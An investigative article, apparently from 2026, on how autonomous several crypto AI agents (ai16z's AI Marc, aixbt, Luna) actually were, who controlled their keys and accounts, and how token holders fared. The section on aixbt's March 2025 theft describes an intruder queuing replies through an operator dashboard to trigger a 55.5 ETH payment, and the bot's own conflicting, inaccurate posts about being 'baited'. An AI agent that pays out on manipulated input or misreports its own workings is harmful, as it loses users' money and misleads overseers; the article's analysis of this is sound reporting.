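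It is less clear who had the keys. Daos.fun gave control of a fund to the person who created it, which suggests that Walters or someone working with him had them. In late October the team put a separate fund for developers, made up of tokens Elijah had donated, into a multisig, a wallet that needs several people's keys to make a payment. Three months later a member asked for "a proper multisig wallet setup" for the treasury. This suggests that the main treasury had weaker protection than the smaller fund, though it doesn't show how many people could sign.

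Castro reports that Walters, defending himself in August 2026 against the charge of being a scammer, wrote that he "had $25m in my wallet" and could have dumped it on everyone. Either of two readings makes sense in that context: he may have meant the fund, since the figure matches its treasury in January 2025, or he may have meant his own tokens.

So people controlled the treasury, but their names and number are uncertain. If the liquidation program ran, it must also have had access to a key for at least some of the tokens. Sealing the keys in a trusted execution environment, where people couldn't reach them, was a stated goal in October, but there is no evidence that the team did this for AI Marc.

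### Who wrote the posts and kept AI Marc running?

The project had two main accounts on X. People openly ran one of them, ai16zdao, which the team moved in the first week to what its recap called "partners in control". AI Marc posted from the other, pmairca. Posts from ai16zdao are therefore no evidence of what the bot could do, although a trader scrolling quickly might not have noticed which account was posting.

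For pmairca, the main evidence is the team's statement of 25 October that the bot posted and replied without human input except for fixes. The statement is believable because the team openly acknowledged in the same notes the trading that did not work yet. But no one outside the team could check how often people stepped in or what they counted as a fix. The launch statement, which also went out on the pmairca account, reads like a company announcement. Somebody could have written it and pasted it in, or prompted the model for it and approved the result.

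Elijah had a similar doubt about Degen Spartan AI. He thought its posts were "too 'human-like' to be real" and that Walters had scammed him, so he messaged Walters and the two talked over video for an hour. The call convinced him, and he later bought his 17% of ai16z. But a call like that can't establish who wrote the posts, even if it shows that the developer knows his subject.

The team created the persona by choosing to imitate Andreessen and writing the character's instructions, and it planned to train a model on his writings. The model then generated the character's sentences, but it did not decide to be a venture capitalist or to challenge Andreessen.

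People also kept the system running. The project called them "partners", but it used that word in several ways. In November 2024, The Block's *Competing AI agent tokens within ai16z community cause debate as prices whipsaw* quoted Walters as saying that "our partners are the developers of the Eliza framework". In the Discord chat, a partner was anyone with at least 100,000 ai16z tokens. In January, the project claimed on its website to have more than 45,000 partners, probably counting everyone who owned the token. An outsider who learns that partners ran an account therefore still knows very little about who had the password.

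Some of the workers are easier to identify, at least by their online names. Jin handled much of the communication and documentation. A developer called Odilitime coordinated with two teams, one working on pmairca and the other on Degen Spartan AI. By late January, a man called Doug, or rhota, was leading the work on Degen Spartan AI. These people fixed bugs and connected new data, and Walters's estimates of the annual cost give some idea of how much work there was. They could presumably have stopped AI Marc at any time. X also stopped it from posting in November 2024 by suspending its account.

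### Walters's defence

Walters had a reasonable answer to the charge that it was all a show. The software existed, anyone could read it, and other developers were using it. By December 2024, people had copied the code about 1,400 times on GitHub, where the team published it. His company had also given more than $250,000 to a Stanford research group to work on trust between agents. He told The Block that ai16z was "more than a memecoin", and the software did outlast the fund.

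In his statement to the community in the first week, he wrote that he was "a bit busy making sure the tech lives up to the promise". He called his project "the first AI fund" in the same statement but described it as something the team was building. The October notes, the FAQ and the roadmap all described autonomous trading as a plan. The Block quoted the FAQ three days after the launch, so the caveat was public by then.

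After the token's peak in January, Andreessen Horowitz demanded that the project stop using a name so close to its own. Walters was discussing a change with the community by 14 January and announced on 26 January that ai16z would become ElizaOS. The project was now presented as a platform for building agents, which moved attention towards the part that worked. The project promised on its website that its team, treasury and decision-making would stay the same. In February it was still using the ai16zdao name for its investment side.

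His defence is sound for the software and for the documents written for people already following the project, but it doesn't cover the fund's page. The team described the fund there as already "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen", which was wrong when they published it. The website's claim three months later about precise trade strategies was at best premature for AI Marc.

A later lawsuit accused the project of advertising an autonomous AI while people operated it by hand. The project's own documents support the claim of manual operation for the trades at launch and the sales in late January, but not for the posts. The team said the agent posted independently, and nobody has shown otherwise. A buyer in October 2024 could have found all the necessary caveats about trading by joining the Discord chat and reading the FAQ, but one who went straight to Daos.fun would have seen the claim of autonomy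 without them.

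## Who runs aixbt, and what did the theft of March 2025 show?

aixbt is an X account that comments on crypto markets. While ai16z promised investors an AI fund manager, aixbt mainly offered them advice, and traders followed it for tips on which tokens might rise next. Its developer, who uses the pseudonym rxbt, launched it in November 2024 through Virtuals Protocol. The following March, an intruder got into the operators' controls and made the account give away 55.5 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), worth about $106,000.

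### What aixbt sold

Most of what aixbt produced was free. According to Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path*, the account posted at about ten minutes past every hour on a token, a project or another crypto topic. It also answered more than 2,000 messages a day from people who tagged it. By mid-January 2025, after less than three months, it had over 300,000 followers.

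BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate* quotes blockchain engineer Cygaar's outline of how aixbt works. One program collects posts from crypto users on X and combines them with blockchain data to find projects worth mentioning. A language model then turns the findings into something people might enjoy reading. Cygaar called the agent part "an interface layer". According to AMBCrypto's *How to use AIXBT to find ‘crypto alphas’ before others*, the system followed more than 400 influential accounts.

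Suppose thirty of those accounts mention FROG in one morning, just as some large purchases appear on the blockchain. The program flags FROG and sends a summary to the model, which writes a dry line about frogs. The developers who wrote the list of accounts and the rules for flagging a token would be mostly responsible for spotting FROG, though followers would credit the model.

The paid product was the terminal, a website with more of the underlying data. Users had to hold 600,000 AIXBT, the agent's token, to get in. AIXBT's *FAQ* describes hourly scores for how quickly interest in a project is growing, and graphs of which communities are spreading the story. Dynamic, which supplied the terminal's login system, says on its page *aixbt* that token holders could ask unlimited questions.

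In January 2025, 600,000 tokens cost more than $200,000, and Khemani doubted that many people would spend that much just for the terminal. Buyers could sell the tokens later, so the requirement worked more like a deposit than a fee, though a risky one. At the price reported in The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the same tokens were worth about $56,000 on the day of the theft.

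### Who wrote the posts?

In the FAQ, the developers say that the agent generates its posts on X from live data "without human interference or sponsorships", but warn that the system is an alpha version (an early test release) and may be inaccurate. *AI agents*, a page on the Ethereum project's website, also describes aixbt as working autonomously, though its writers may have taken the developers' word for it.

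There is quite good evidence that aixbt's replies were automated. Khemani was 99% sure that nobody wrote them by hand or approved them one at a time. A public log showed the program drafting and assessing each reply before it went out. aixbt also posted 2,000 replies a day, or one every 43 seconds, day and night. When Khemani asked about football, it answered that Manchester City were competing with Liverpool for the league title, which had been true a year earlier. Language models often make this kind of mistake because their training data stops at a certain date.

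Someone could have checked every reply in about five and a half hours a day, at ten seconds each. But the log showed replies going through in real time, so someone would have had to be on duty around the clock. Occasional interference is harder to rule out, because one reply a week typed by a team member would have been hidden among about 14,000 others.

The hourly posts had no public log, and Khemani concluded that outsiders could not determine who wrote them. Their regular timing suggests automation, but one person could write all 24 in the morning and schedule them. So the best evidence that aixbt worked by itself concerns the replies, which mattered less than the hourly posts because each answered one person rather than introducing tokens to the whole audience.

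Khemani guessed that the developers mostly chose which accounts and which parts of the market the system followed. A post about a new token called MIRA fits this guess. MIRA's market capitalisation had gone from nothing to $70 million in a few hours. aixbt's post reflected the excitement but misstated what the project did, as a program with little information might. A person in a hurry could also have made that mistake.

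Khemani also warned that the developers could influence posts without writing any. A project could pay them to feed the system extra material about its token, or only flattering material. Khemani did not report that anyone had done this. The developers' denial of sponsorships may well be true, but outsiders would need to see the data going into the model to check it.

rxbt was not the only person with some access to the project's systems. According to Dynamic, aixbt's team wanted a login system that could give its moderators special features. That request concerned the terminal, so it isn't evidence that moderators could post on X.

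### 18 March 2025

The stolen ETH was in a wallet run through Simulacrum, a service that turns social media posts into payments. Its maker, Empyreal, advertises token trading and tipping "through simple social media posts". According to a research note by FSInsight (2024), each social media profile doubles as a wallet, so users don't have to look after a secret key. They post what they want to do, and validators check the post and send the transaction to the blockchain. The Drops, which hosts documentation for the service, also describes users broadcasting transactions on social media instead of using a wallet.

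Suppose Mara gives Pip a wallet like this. Pip posts "send 1 ETH to @frogfan", the service confirms that the post came from Pip's account, and the payment goes through. Mara no longer has to store a private key where Pip's program can reach it. But anyone who can post from Pip's account can now spend Pip's money, because their posts would pass the same check.

A hacker seems to have stolen ETH from aixbt by getting into a dashboard for the agent at 2 a.m. UTC and queuing "2 malicious replies", according to rxbt's incident report, much of which Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* reproduces. Collymore's *aixbt agent reportedly tricked into sending 55.50 ETH to now-deleted-account* (2025) notes that the blockchain recorded a transfer of 55.5 ETH. Someone seems to have deleted the posts that led up to it, and X suspended the account of the apparent thief,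 whom the AI Incident Database's *RXBT* page lists as 0xhungusman.

The team moved to new servers, changed its keys and suspended access to the dashboard. rxbt told followers that the loss would not affect development. The AIXBT token still fell more than 21% that day.

aixbt had meanwhile posted a different explanation. It said that it "got baited into sending 55.50 eth to anon" and had learned a hard lesson about automating large payments. That would mean someone had talked the model into paying, which is a known weakness of language models. rxbt denied it, saying the theft was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that the agent had safeguards. The statement did not explain what these were. They could have been limits in the code, instructions to the model or a person checking unusual requests.

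Reporters' accounts of the attack obscure this disagreement. *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* (2025), a Cryptonews report copied in the AI Incident Database, says that the intruder queued two fraudulent "prompts", whereas rxbt had written "replies". The difference matters because a prompt goes into the model, which might refuse it, while a reply is finished text. If rxbt chose the word carefully, the intruder bypassed the model, and aixbt's software did not decide to make the payment.

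The Block thought the attacker had probably both coaxed the bot with posts and gained control of part of its system, but reported that nobody had yet published a detailed technical account. When aixbt posted that its "simu wallet was cooked", The Block took this to mean a simulation wallet for building model portfolios. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked*, an AI-generated summary, uses the same term. But the stolen ETH was real, and rxbt's report names Simulacrum, which suggests that "simu" referred to that instead.

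rxbt's version is more believable than aixbt's, although it needs some caution. rxbt had a reason to protect the model's reputation, since few people would want financial advice from an agent that hands over $106,000 when a stranger asks. But rxbt's explanation was embarrassing too. It meant admitting that someone at a dashboard could queue replies for an account whose developers advertised posts without human interference.

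aixbt's posts about the theft were also inconsistent. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the account seemed to put the total loss at only 30 ETH, which doesn't match the blockchain. After rxbt's denial, the account stopped talking about being baited and promised better security "after server migration". So at least some of what it posted was wrong, even if rxbt's version is wrong as well.

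A language model has no direct view of the server it runs on. After the theft, aixbt's prompt may have included posts from people who assumed that someone had tricked it, and later rxbt's correction. This would explain both stories, but so would a team member writing some of aixbt's posts. In either case, aixbt's posts are poor evidence about how it works, including any post claiming that nobody controls it.

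### What the dashboard proves

If rxbt's report is accurate, an intruder used the dashboard to publish replies as aixbt and, through Simulacrum, to make payments. The team presumably could do at least as much, since the dashboard was its own. If so, "without human interference" can't mean that people were unable to interfere, though the developers may have meant only that nobody did.

The theft doesn't show how often the team queued replies itself. The intruder could have used the dashboard whether the team did so fifty times a day or never. There are ordinary reasons to build a dashboard, such as needing to restart the program or clear its backlog if it crashes or starts repeating itself. A queue is also unsurprising in a system that sends 2,000 replies a day.

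rxbt's report mentions replies, so it also leaves open whether anyone could use the dashboard to write the hourly posts. It would be odd if the team could control one and not the other, since it ran the whole system. But that is a guess about how the software worked. A record of everything in the queue, marked to show whether the model or a person had added it, would go a long way towards settling the matter. The team does not seem to have published one.

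The dashboard is a reason to question some earlier stories about aixbt. In December 2024, a token called CHAOS reached a market capitalisation of $25 million within a day of its launch. *AIXBT’s CHAOS Token Hits $25M Market Cap Within 24 Hours Of Launch* (2024) credits aixbt with launching it and describes its origin as a "spontaneous interaction" on X. The model may have produced aixbt's side of the exchange unprompted. If the team already had a similar dashboard, a person could have written it, though nobody has shown that this happened.

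In response to aixbt's "lesson" about automating large payments, Protos also wrote that it was unclear how the account could remove automation and remain an AI agent. But the team could have required a person to approve payments above, say, 1 ETH without changing the posts. Most followers might not have noticed, since aixbt's business was commentary.

### How good were the tips?

The highest figure for aixbt's accuracy is 83%. AMBCrypto attributes it to a late-2024 analysis by someone called Pix On Chain, which supposedly cited huge gains in tokens such as SAINT and ANON. AMBCrypto found that the original analysis was no longer available, so readers can't tell which tips the analyst counted or how long a token had to stay up for a tip to be considered correct.

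BeInCrypto reported a much lower figure in January 2025, using data from a site called Sentient Market. Of 416 tokens that aixbt had promoted, 48% had gone up, and the average return was 19%. These figures can both be true if the winners rose by more than the losers fell. For example, if 48 of 100 tokens rose by 80% and 52 fell by 37%, someone who bought equal amounts of all 100 would have gained about 19%, even though a token picked at random was slightly more likely to have fallen than risen.

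The figures of 83% and 48% may also measure different things. Suppose aixbt mentions a token at $1, and the price rises to $1.30 within an hour but is down to 80 cents a week later. An analyst who counts any rise after the post would call this a success, but one who checks the price after a week would not. Khemani, who also used Sentient Market to track the account, found a similar pattern. Prices did jump after posts, especially for tokens with a market capitalisation below $100 million, but most tokens went back to normal trading within hours.

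aixbt may have caused those jumps rather than predicted them. If a few hundred of its 300,000 followers bought a small token straight after a post, they could push up the price. The post would then look like a correct forecast, and the followers who bought last would probably lose money. Khemani's best example is PIPPIN, which rose more than 600% after aixbt described it as undervalued on 9 January 2025. Khemani thought the post had made traders notice overlooked work by PIPPIN's founder. If so, aixbt had found something useful, but it had also caused part of the rise.

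Aixbt less clearly affected the prices of larger tokens. BeInCrypto notes that Mog Coin rose nearly 18% shortly after aixbt mentioned it, taking its market capitalisation to $1 billion. The post could have contributed, but so could anything else that moved the market that day. Some users also complained that aixbt was positive about every token. An account like that would have a good record when most prices were rising and a bad one when they were falling, with no skill involved.

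There doesn't seem to be a scholarly study of aixbt's effect on prices. A useful one would compare each token it mentioned with similar tokens it didn't mention over the same hours. It would also check whether the price had started rising before the post, since the system was designed to find tokens that people were already discussing, which Plisio's *AIXBT Explained* describes as its main strength. Vasileva (2025), in *Trader uses AIXBT to scout winning memecoins and AI coins*, reports that most of the trades in one trader's January 2025 experiment made a short-term profit. But the trades also coincided with the early stages of rallies, so the experiment can't replace a controlled study.

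AMBCrypto mentions that aixbt once promoted the wrong token contract (the address that identifies a token on the blockchain), sending people to a different token from the one it was discussing. Traders bought the wrong token anyway and its price rose, so most of these measures would count the mistaken tip as a success.

### aixbt in 2026

aixbt has carried on as a data service. Alchemy's *AIXBT*, a directory entry, describes a platform that finds new stories and price signals in crypto. Traders can still read these in the terminal, and developers can now connect their own trading bots and AI agents to the same data. Rabbit, in *What Is aixbt?*, also describes a system that tracks crypto discussions on X. None of this requires aixbt to have a wallet.

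The token has done much worse than the service. Blockworks' *aixbt (AIXBT) Live Price, Data & Chart History* put its market capitalisation at $12.8 million in 2026, down about 97% from $400 million or more in January 2025, and rated attention to it as "Very Low". At that price, the 600,000 tokens once needed for access to the terminal would cost less than $8,000. rxbt remains pseudonymous, and customers still have to rely on the developers' own account of how much the team intervenes.

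## How much of Luna's success was her creators' work?

aixbt came from an outside developer who used Virtuals Protocol to launch it. Virtuals' own flagship was Luna, an animated singer with hundreds of thousands of TikTok followers. In October 2024 the team connected Luna to an X account and a crypto wallet, and it soon had a reputation as a pop star that posted, tipped fans and hired people on its own initiative.

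Jansen Teng, co-founder and chief executive of Virtuals, tells much of Luna's history in Analyse Asia's *Virtuals Protocol and the intersection of Agentic AI & Web3*. The interviewer, Bernard Leong, disclosed that he advised the company and held some of its tokens. Teng faced no hostile questions, so his admissions about what Luna couldn't do are probably accurate.

There is also an interview with Luna itself, When Shift Happens' *I interviewed Luna* (2025). The team had created the character and set up the software that answered, so the answers show how the team's product described itself and aren't a witness's account of what happened.

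### From girl band to agent

Teng and his co-founder, Tiew Wee Kee, started out in crypto gaming. Solana Compass' *Luna*, a directory entry that doesn't cite sources for its individual claims, says they founded a gaming guild called PathDAO in 2021. After crypto prices collapsed in 2022, they started building their own projects. One idea was to make AI influencers like Neuro-sama, an animated character that chats with viewers on the streaming site Twitch.

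Luna first appeared in a virtual K-pop trio called AI-DOL. AI Idol's *Our First Virtual Kpop Band*, the maker's page, introduces Iona as the leader, Olyn as the main dancer and Luna as the "visual and sub-vocalist" ("visual" means the member known for their looks). Teng calls Luna one of "our incubation projects" and says the AI influencers made $5,000 to $10,000 a month on TikTok at first. He also says Luna "wasn't fully autonomous" at this stage, although it already ran on several language models and video generators.

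The publicity made stronger claims. In August 2024, PR Newswire's *AI-DOL* (2024) announced agents that could stream all day, "eliminating the need for human intervention", but also said the company was still building its livestreaming on TikTok. AAP's *AI-DOL*, a copy of the release, credits the platform with "full autonomy". An earlier release, published by Startup Recipe, said the band was "on track" for more than a million TikTok followers one month after its launch. By October, Luna had about 500,000, according to *this week i'm a sentientcoin maxi* (Cornelius, 2024), an enthusiastic newsletter about crypto products.

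That was still a large audience, and the team had built it before connecting Luna to X or a wallet. The TikTok account used the band's name, so some followers may have come for Iona or Olyn.

Virtuals spent the first half of 2024 working on software for other developers, but Teng says few of them adopted it. He and his colleagues then turned to buyers who wanted to "speculate for the upside". Their launchpad opened in October, according to Cerebral Valley's *Virtuals is building the co-ownership layer for AI agents*. Each new agent came with a billion tokens, which traded against VIRTUAL, the platform's own token. Iona and Olyn also got tokens. Anyone could create an agent, but Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, noted that Virtuals itself had launched most of the early ones.

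Luna was an advertisement for the launchpad. Teng says the team wanted to show the crypto world what an autonomous agent could do, so it combined its TikTok star with the planning software it had been testing on Roblox. That software was the basis of the GAME framework.

Backpack's *What is Virtuals and the AI agents* dates Luna's first post, "hello kittens", to 15 October 2024 and its token to the next day. According to Solana Compass, Luna did not control its X account without human oversight until 21 October. If both are right, people were still at least partly involved in running the account when the token went on sale. But Solana Compass also dates a job Luna did in December 2024 to 2025, so its dates need checking.

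About twelve people worked on Luna, including 3D modellers, marketers and software engineers. Solana Compass names the creative lead only as whip_queen_, and says the team included a co-founder of one of Malaysia's largest TikTok marketing agencies. The co-founder's involvement may explain Luna's TikTok following better than the language model does. Asked about its "parents" in the podcast interview, Luna credited Whip Queen with its livestreaming abilities and with shaping its personality and style. The team presumably supplied that information and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a person's role in an agent it was promoting as independent.

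### The livestream

Of Luna's feats, the continuous livestream most clearly depended on software. She answered viewers' comments in real time, day and night. People could have done this in shifts, but their wages would probably have used up the few thousand dollars a month that such characters earned on TikTok.

The team came up with the stream and built it. Viewers paid for it through tips, which could trigger a dance, a new outfit or a change of backdrop. The developers had decided beforehand what a tip would do. The model mainly contributed the conversation. The team had not yet added live singing on request, which it planned for early 2025.

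Cornelius reports that Luna made almost $100,000 in streaming tips in the week or so after its launch on Virtuals. That rate, about $430,000 a month, is 43 times the top of Teng's range for TikTok. Luna's conversation can't have improved that much in a few months. Virtuals also streamed Luna on its own site, where fans could tip in LUNA tokens and Luna commented on trades in the token. Many of the new tippers were probably traders, and some would have profited if the stream attracted more buyers.

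The directory Solana Compass gives an even higher figure of $1.2 million a month in tips. In the podcast interview, Luna gave $1.2 million as its total net worth, so the directory may have mistaken net worth for monthly tips.

### Did the model choose whom to tip?

Luna began tipping followers in late October, on the 26th according to Solana Compass. Four Pillars describes a campaign in which Luna sent LUNA tokens to people who put a wallet address in their X profile. The address had to be on Base, a blockchain developed by the crypto exchange Coinbase. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, was among those who welcomed the campaign, which was good publicity for Base.

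Teng's argument that the model did the tipping is based on how GAME's planners work. A person sets a goal, such as gaining 100,000 followers, and the planners choose the actions, which can include using the wallet. If Teng is right, nobody had to tell Luna to tip a particular fan.

This is plausible, because sending small payments is easy to automate and GAME could let a model choose the recipient. But the team, in Teng's words, "gave her the ability to control a crypto wallet". Developers also had to provide the code for sending tokens and some way of finding the addresses in people's profiles. Cornelius wrote that an agent like Luna would need "a ton of help and specific instructions" to use a wallet effectively. He was introducing a product meant to solve that problem, but his point fits Teng's description. The model may have chosen the recipients, the timing and perhaps the amounts, while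 the team made tipping possible and probably planned the campaign.

It is less clear who else could spend the money. Teng says that agents can control their wallets autonomously, but also that developers can draw on an agent's wallet, which receives a 1% fee on trades in the agent's token, and that token holders control its spending. He may have been describing different stages or different agents. Four Pillars reported that the shared treasuries weren't active yet, so control by token holders was probably still a plan when the tipping began. If Luna's developers could draw on her wallet, they could have sent a tip from it.

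*AI agents*, the page on the Ethereum project's website, links to Luna's wallet, so anyone can look up its payments. Small transfers to followers would show that the tips were real, but not whether the software or a developer sent them. Teng, Four Pillars and Cornelius present the tipping as autonomous without citing any transactions. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the wallet's payments with Luna's posts, so the team's claim of autonomy rests on its description of the software.

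Such a comparison would still be worth making. Identical payments at fixed intervals would suggest a simple script. If the payments stopped for eight hours every night, a person might have been sending them. Varied payments that followed Luna's conversations with the recipients would fit Teng's account best, though an employee could produce the same pattern.

### What the display of Luna's reasoning could show

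Virtuals also ran a public website, the terminal, that displayed what the team called Luna's "sentient brain". According to Teng, visitors could watch both levels of planning and the resulting actions in real time. Cornelius described seeing Luna reason about how to grow its audience. Teng says the display shocked the crypto community into recognising what autonomous agents could do.

Suppose Mara builds a similar page for Pip. At 3:15 it shows the line "frogfan made a good joke, so I will tip him", and 20 seconds later the blockchain records a payment to frogfan. Visitors can tell that the explanation came before the payment. If this happens hundreds of times a day, they can also be fairly confident that software is writing the explanations, because few people would want to write that many.

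But frogfan might be Mara's cousin, and Mara's instructions might tell Pip to reward anyone who jokes about frogs. The page would show the same line either way, because it displays the plan but not the instructions. Mara also runs the page, so she can hide an entry or make a payment that never appears there. Even if she hides nothing, the stated reason may not explain Pip's choice, because a model prompted for a reason will generate one whether or not it is the real one.

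Luna's terminal had the same weaknesses, because Virtuals ran both the agent and the website. It was still decent evidence that a model was producing plans, but visitors would also have needed to see the goal, the list of actions and the team's descriptions of those actions to tell how much of each plan came from the developers.

### The mural and the $1 pictures

Luna's reputation as an employer comes mostly from a street-art contest. *AI agents* says Luna selected the winners of #LunaMuralChallenge and paid them from its wallet, and calls this the first time an AI had hired humans for crypto. *Annual salary of $365,000, Story Protocol hired an AI Agent* (Ismay, 2024) says Luna organised the contest autonomously and paid a $500 prize. In the podcast interview, Luna's answer describes commissioning one artist for $500.

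"Hiring" fits a commission better than a contest, and most of the accounts describe a contest. An artist who accepts a commission expects to be paid, whereas a contestant might paint a wall and get nothing.

When the podcast host asked where the idea of employing people came from, Luna replied that the idea was its own, a way to "flip the script" on AI taking people's jobs. The other accounts don't show whether the model or one of the marketers thought of it. A planner with the goal of becoming famous could well have proposed it, but the marketers had the same goal. The accounts also don't explain how Luna compared the murals. The model might have assessed photographs or counted likes, or someone on the team might have drawn up a shortlist. The money apparently came from Luna's wallet, and people painted the murals.

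Ismay also reports that Luna bought pictures from STIX, another agent, for $1 each. This may have involved less human work than the contest, because one program can pay another for an image without anyone visiting a wall. People must still have set up both agents, and an ordinary script could have placed the orders.

### The internship

In December 2024 Luna got a job running the X account of Story Protocol, a blockchain company that deals in intellectual property. According to Ismay, the terms were a seven-day trial with two posts a day at 500 USDC each (USDC is a token meant to stay worth one dollar), plus a bonus for posts that passed 100,000 views. The "annual salary" of $365,000 was what Luna would earn if the trial lasted a year.

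Blockmedia's *Story Protocol Hires AI Agent as Intern* reports that Story paid 7,000 USDC at the end of the week. This is the fee for 14 posts, so Luna doesn't seem to have earned a bonus. When Ismay's article appeared on 23 December, the first post had 60,500 views, and the next 12 had averaged 18,000. Luna had almost reached the week's quota within about two days, which suggests that software was writing the posts.

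Story announced the job, but neither article identifies who arranged it for Luna. Employees of Story and Virtuals probably did, since both companies had something to promote. Four days before the internship began, Story had launched a system for trades between agents, and Virtuals' GAME was to be among the first frameworks it supported. Someone at Story must also have given the software, or the people running it, access to the account.

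The model may have written every post, but Story probably told it what to write about. One post said the secret to making agents more efficient was "programmable IP", which Story was selling. Others were about AI replacing people. Luna's podcast answers say it fired a human intern and rehired him for less pay, then call this "more of a social experiment". Only Story could have stopped paying him, whatever Luna posted. Blockmedia reports that Luna announced it was terminating human interns, but doesn't name anyone who lost a job.

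### The performances

The evidence for Luna's stage career is even thinner. *AI agents* says that Luna performed live at a music festival, which it does not name. In the January 2025 podcast, Luna's answers claim more than a dozen live shows and describe an upcoming appearance with DJ Wukong at EDC Thailand, a dance music festival. Luna would appear on the screen behind him and make music on the spot, guided by sensors that tracked the crowd's mood.

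The plan would have needed a festival booking, a human DJ, and people to install the sensors and the screen. It is unclear from these accounts who paid for any of it, or whether the model generated music during a show. Luna's record label was called Music by Virtuals, so the company that made her had probably set it up.

Luna's answers also mention music producers and vocal coaches who worked on its voice. People helped choose how the singing on its Japanese single sounded, even if a model generated it.

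### How independent did the team think Luna was?

The podcast's host introduced Luna as able to "think and act alone without any external human help". When he asked how autonomous she was, with ten meaning fully autonomous, the answer was "a solid eight", with "some scripted elements". According to a later answer, Luna couldn't yet start a conversation or task without a prompt from a person or a trigger event. Neither answer is strong evidence of how autonomous Luna was, because a model can generate a modest answer as easily as a boastful one.

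Teng's own scale is more useful because he explains the levels. On his scale of one to six, he places the agents his team was then testing at level three, where a person sets the goal and the agent works towards it with little further help. This seems about right for Luna's posts and possibly its tips, but it doesn't cover negotiating with Story or booking a festival.

The team later relaunched the character. *Luna 2.0 is back and it's bringing Pixar-quality AI content to Web3*, a piece on the site of the marketing company EAK Digital, calls this a "massive comeback" and presents Luna as the head of an AI media studio. In K-pop a comeback is just a new release, so Luna may not have stopped working. The studio promised 20 seconds of animation with "no editor, no animator", though the customer would still have to supply an image and a line of text.

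## How many agents traded by themselves, and how did token buyers fare?

ai16z, aixbt and Luna were three of the thousands of agents that people launched in 2024 and 2025. By September 2025, Virtuals alone had more than 17,000. Nobody knows how many of them made trades without a person, because the published counts are of projects that claimed to do something of the kind. Shen and colleagues, for example, put 185 projects in a category for agents that trade or manage portfolios, but they sorted projects by their listings and their own descriptions.

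Yu and colleagues have come closest to checking the claims. Two of the three work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Much as one would expect from people in the industry, they treat the sector's losses as signs of an immature market rather than a flawed business model, but most of their findings are unflattering to the industry.

### Ten projects out of 1,900

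The researchers began with about 1,900 AI projects whose tokens traded publicly, plus 182 from a database of venture funding. They kept the 1,035 that operated on public blockchains, were mainly for investment and presented themselves as using AI. From these they chose ten by judgement, favouring large projects but including a range of strategies, sources of money and degrees of openness.

The researchers counted three of the ten agents as trading with pooled funds: ai16z, Axelrod and Alpha Arena. Two more, Axal and Giza, moved customers' deposits between services that pay a return. The other five, including aixbt and Truth Terminal, gave advice or simulated trades.

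The researchers wanted a variety of projects and say that their sample isn't representative, so the result doesn't mean that 30% of agents traded. A different choice of ten could easily have included one trader or six.

Even the count of three may be too high. Alpha Arena is a contest in which language models trade a start-up's own money, not investors' funds. Axelrod's treasury peaked at $2,244. ai16z is on the list as an autonomous trading system, but the project's own records don't show AI Marc choosing an investment. Axal and Giza, however, may have needed less human help than some of the "traders", because a program that moves deposits to wherever they earn most can run unattended.

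Four of the projects had public wallets: aixbt, Axelrod, ai16z and Alpha Arena. The researchers could see payments going in and out, but could not tell whether software or a person had started them. They suggest several technical ways to make this checkable in future.

They write in their abstract that many of the sampled projects "do not yet provide clear evidence" of trading autonomously. Their conclusion makes a stronger claim, that "most agents do not autonomously execute trades". The evidence from the ten projects supports the first claim, but the second, which may also be true, needs other evidence.

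### What the framework teams told the researchers

Interviews with core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals are better evidence for the second statement, because these contributors had seen many more agents than the ten in the sample.

The Virtuals team said that most agents on its platform were basic API integrations, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level". An API lets one program use another, so a basic integration might fetch a token's price, pass it to a language model and post the reply. The team had noticed that successful agents tended to have founders who used their real names and knew something about trading, while good programmers with no trading experience struggled.

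The Eliza team described its original aim as "aggregating alpha". Alpha is traders' slang for information or skill that lets someone beat the market. The team hoped to extract it from social media, blockchain data and private tips, then bet on small memecoins before other people noticed them. But the team said large language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. It now saw the marketplace of trust, where people supply the ideas, as the software's ultimate purpose.

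Both teams had reasons to exaggerate what their software could do, so it is somewhat more credible when they play it down. But they may also have preferred to blame bad results on whoever built the agent. Neither team gave a number, and "not a ton" could still mean 170 agents trading by themselves, which is 1% of the 17,000 on Virtuals.

### How to work out what a holder made

The researchers also calculated how much money people made or lost on the tokens of 11 projects on the Solana blockchain. Seven used ElizaOS, and the other four were Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO. The researchers left out tokens launched on Virtuals because buyers there had to get VIRTUAL first, and they could not tell which agent each buyer wanted it for. The results therefore don't cover the tokens of aixbt or Luna.

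Suppose Nina buys 100 PIP at $1 and another 100 at $3. She later sells 150 at $2, and the price then drops to 50 cents. The method assumes that she sold her oldest tokens first:

- The first 100 tokens cost her $1 each and sold for $2, a gain of $100.
- The next 50 cost $3 each and sold for $2, a loss of $50.
- She still has 50 tokens, which cost $150 and are now worth $25, a loss of $125 on paper.

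Altogether she is down $75. This matches her own experience, since she paid $400, got $300 back and has $25 worth of tokens left.

The researchers did this for every wallet using its balance at the end of each day, because they didn't have a list of trades. They counted an increase as a purchase at that day's median price and a decrease as a sale. They acknowledge that this treats gifts and transfers as trades.

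If Mara gives Nina 1,000 PIP as a prize when the price is $2, the method counts this as a $2,000 purchase. When the price falls to 10 cents, Nina appears to have lost $1,900, although she never spent anything. Moving tokens between her own wallets causes a different problem. If she buys 100 PIP at $1, moves them to a second wallet when the price is $3, and keeps them until it reaches 50 cents, the first wallet shows a gain of $200 and the second a loss of $250. The total is correct, but the method counts Nina as two traders, one with a large gain and one with a large loss.

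### Who lost the money

At the end of February 2026, the 11 groups of holders were down a combined $191.7 million. The researchers' count of 925,323 holders is the sum of the figures for each project, so anyone who held three of the tokens, or spread one token over three wallets, is counted three times.

Yu and colleagues list the average result and the number of wallets for each project, so multiplying the two shows where the loss came from:

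| Project | Wallets | Combined result | Median wallet | Wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$4.5 million | −$3.93 | 26.1% |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | −$0.01 | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | −$0.19 | 23.7% |
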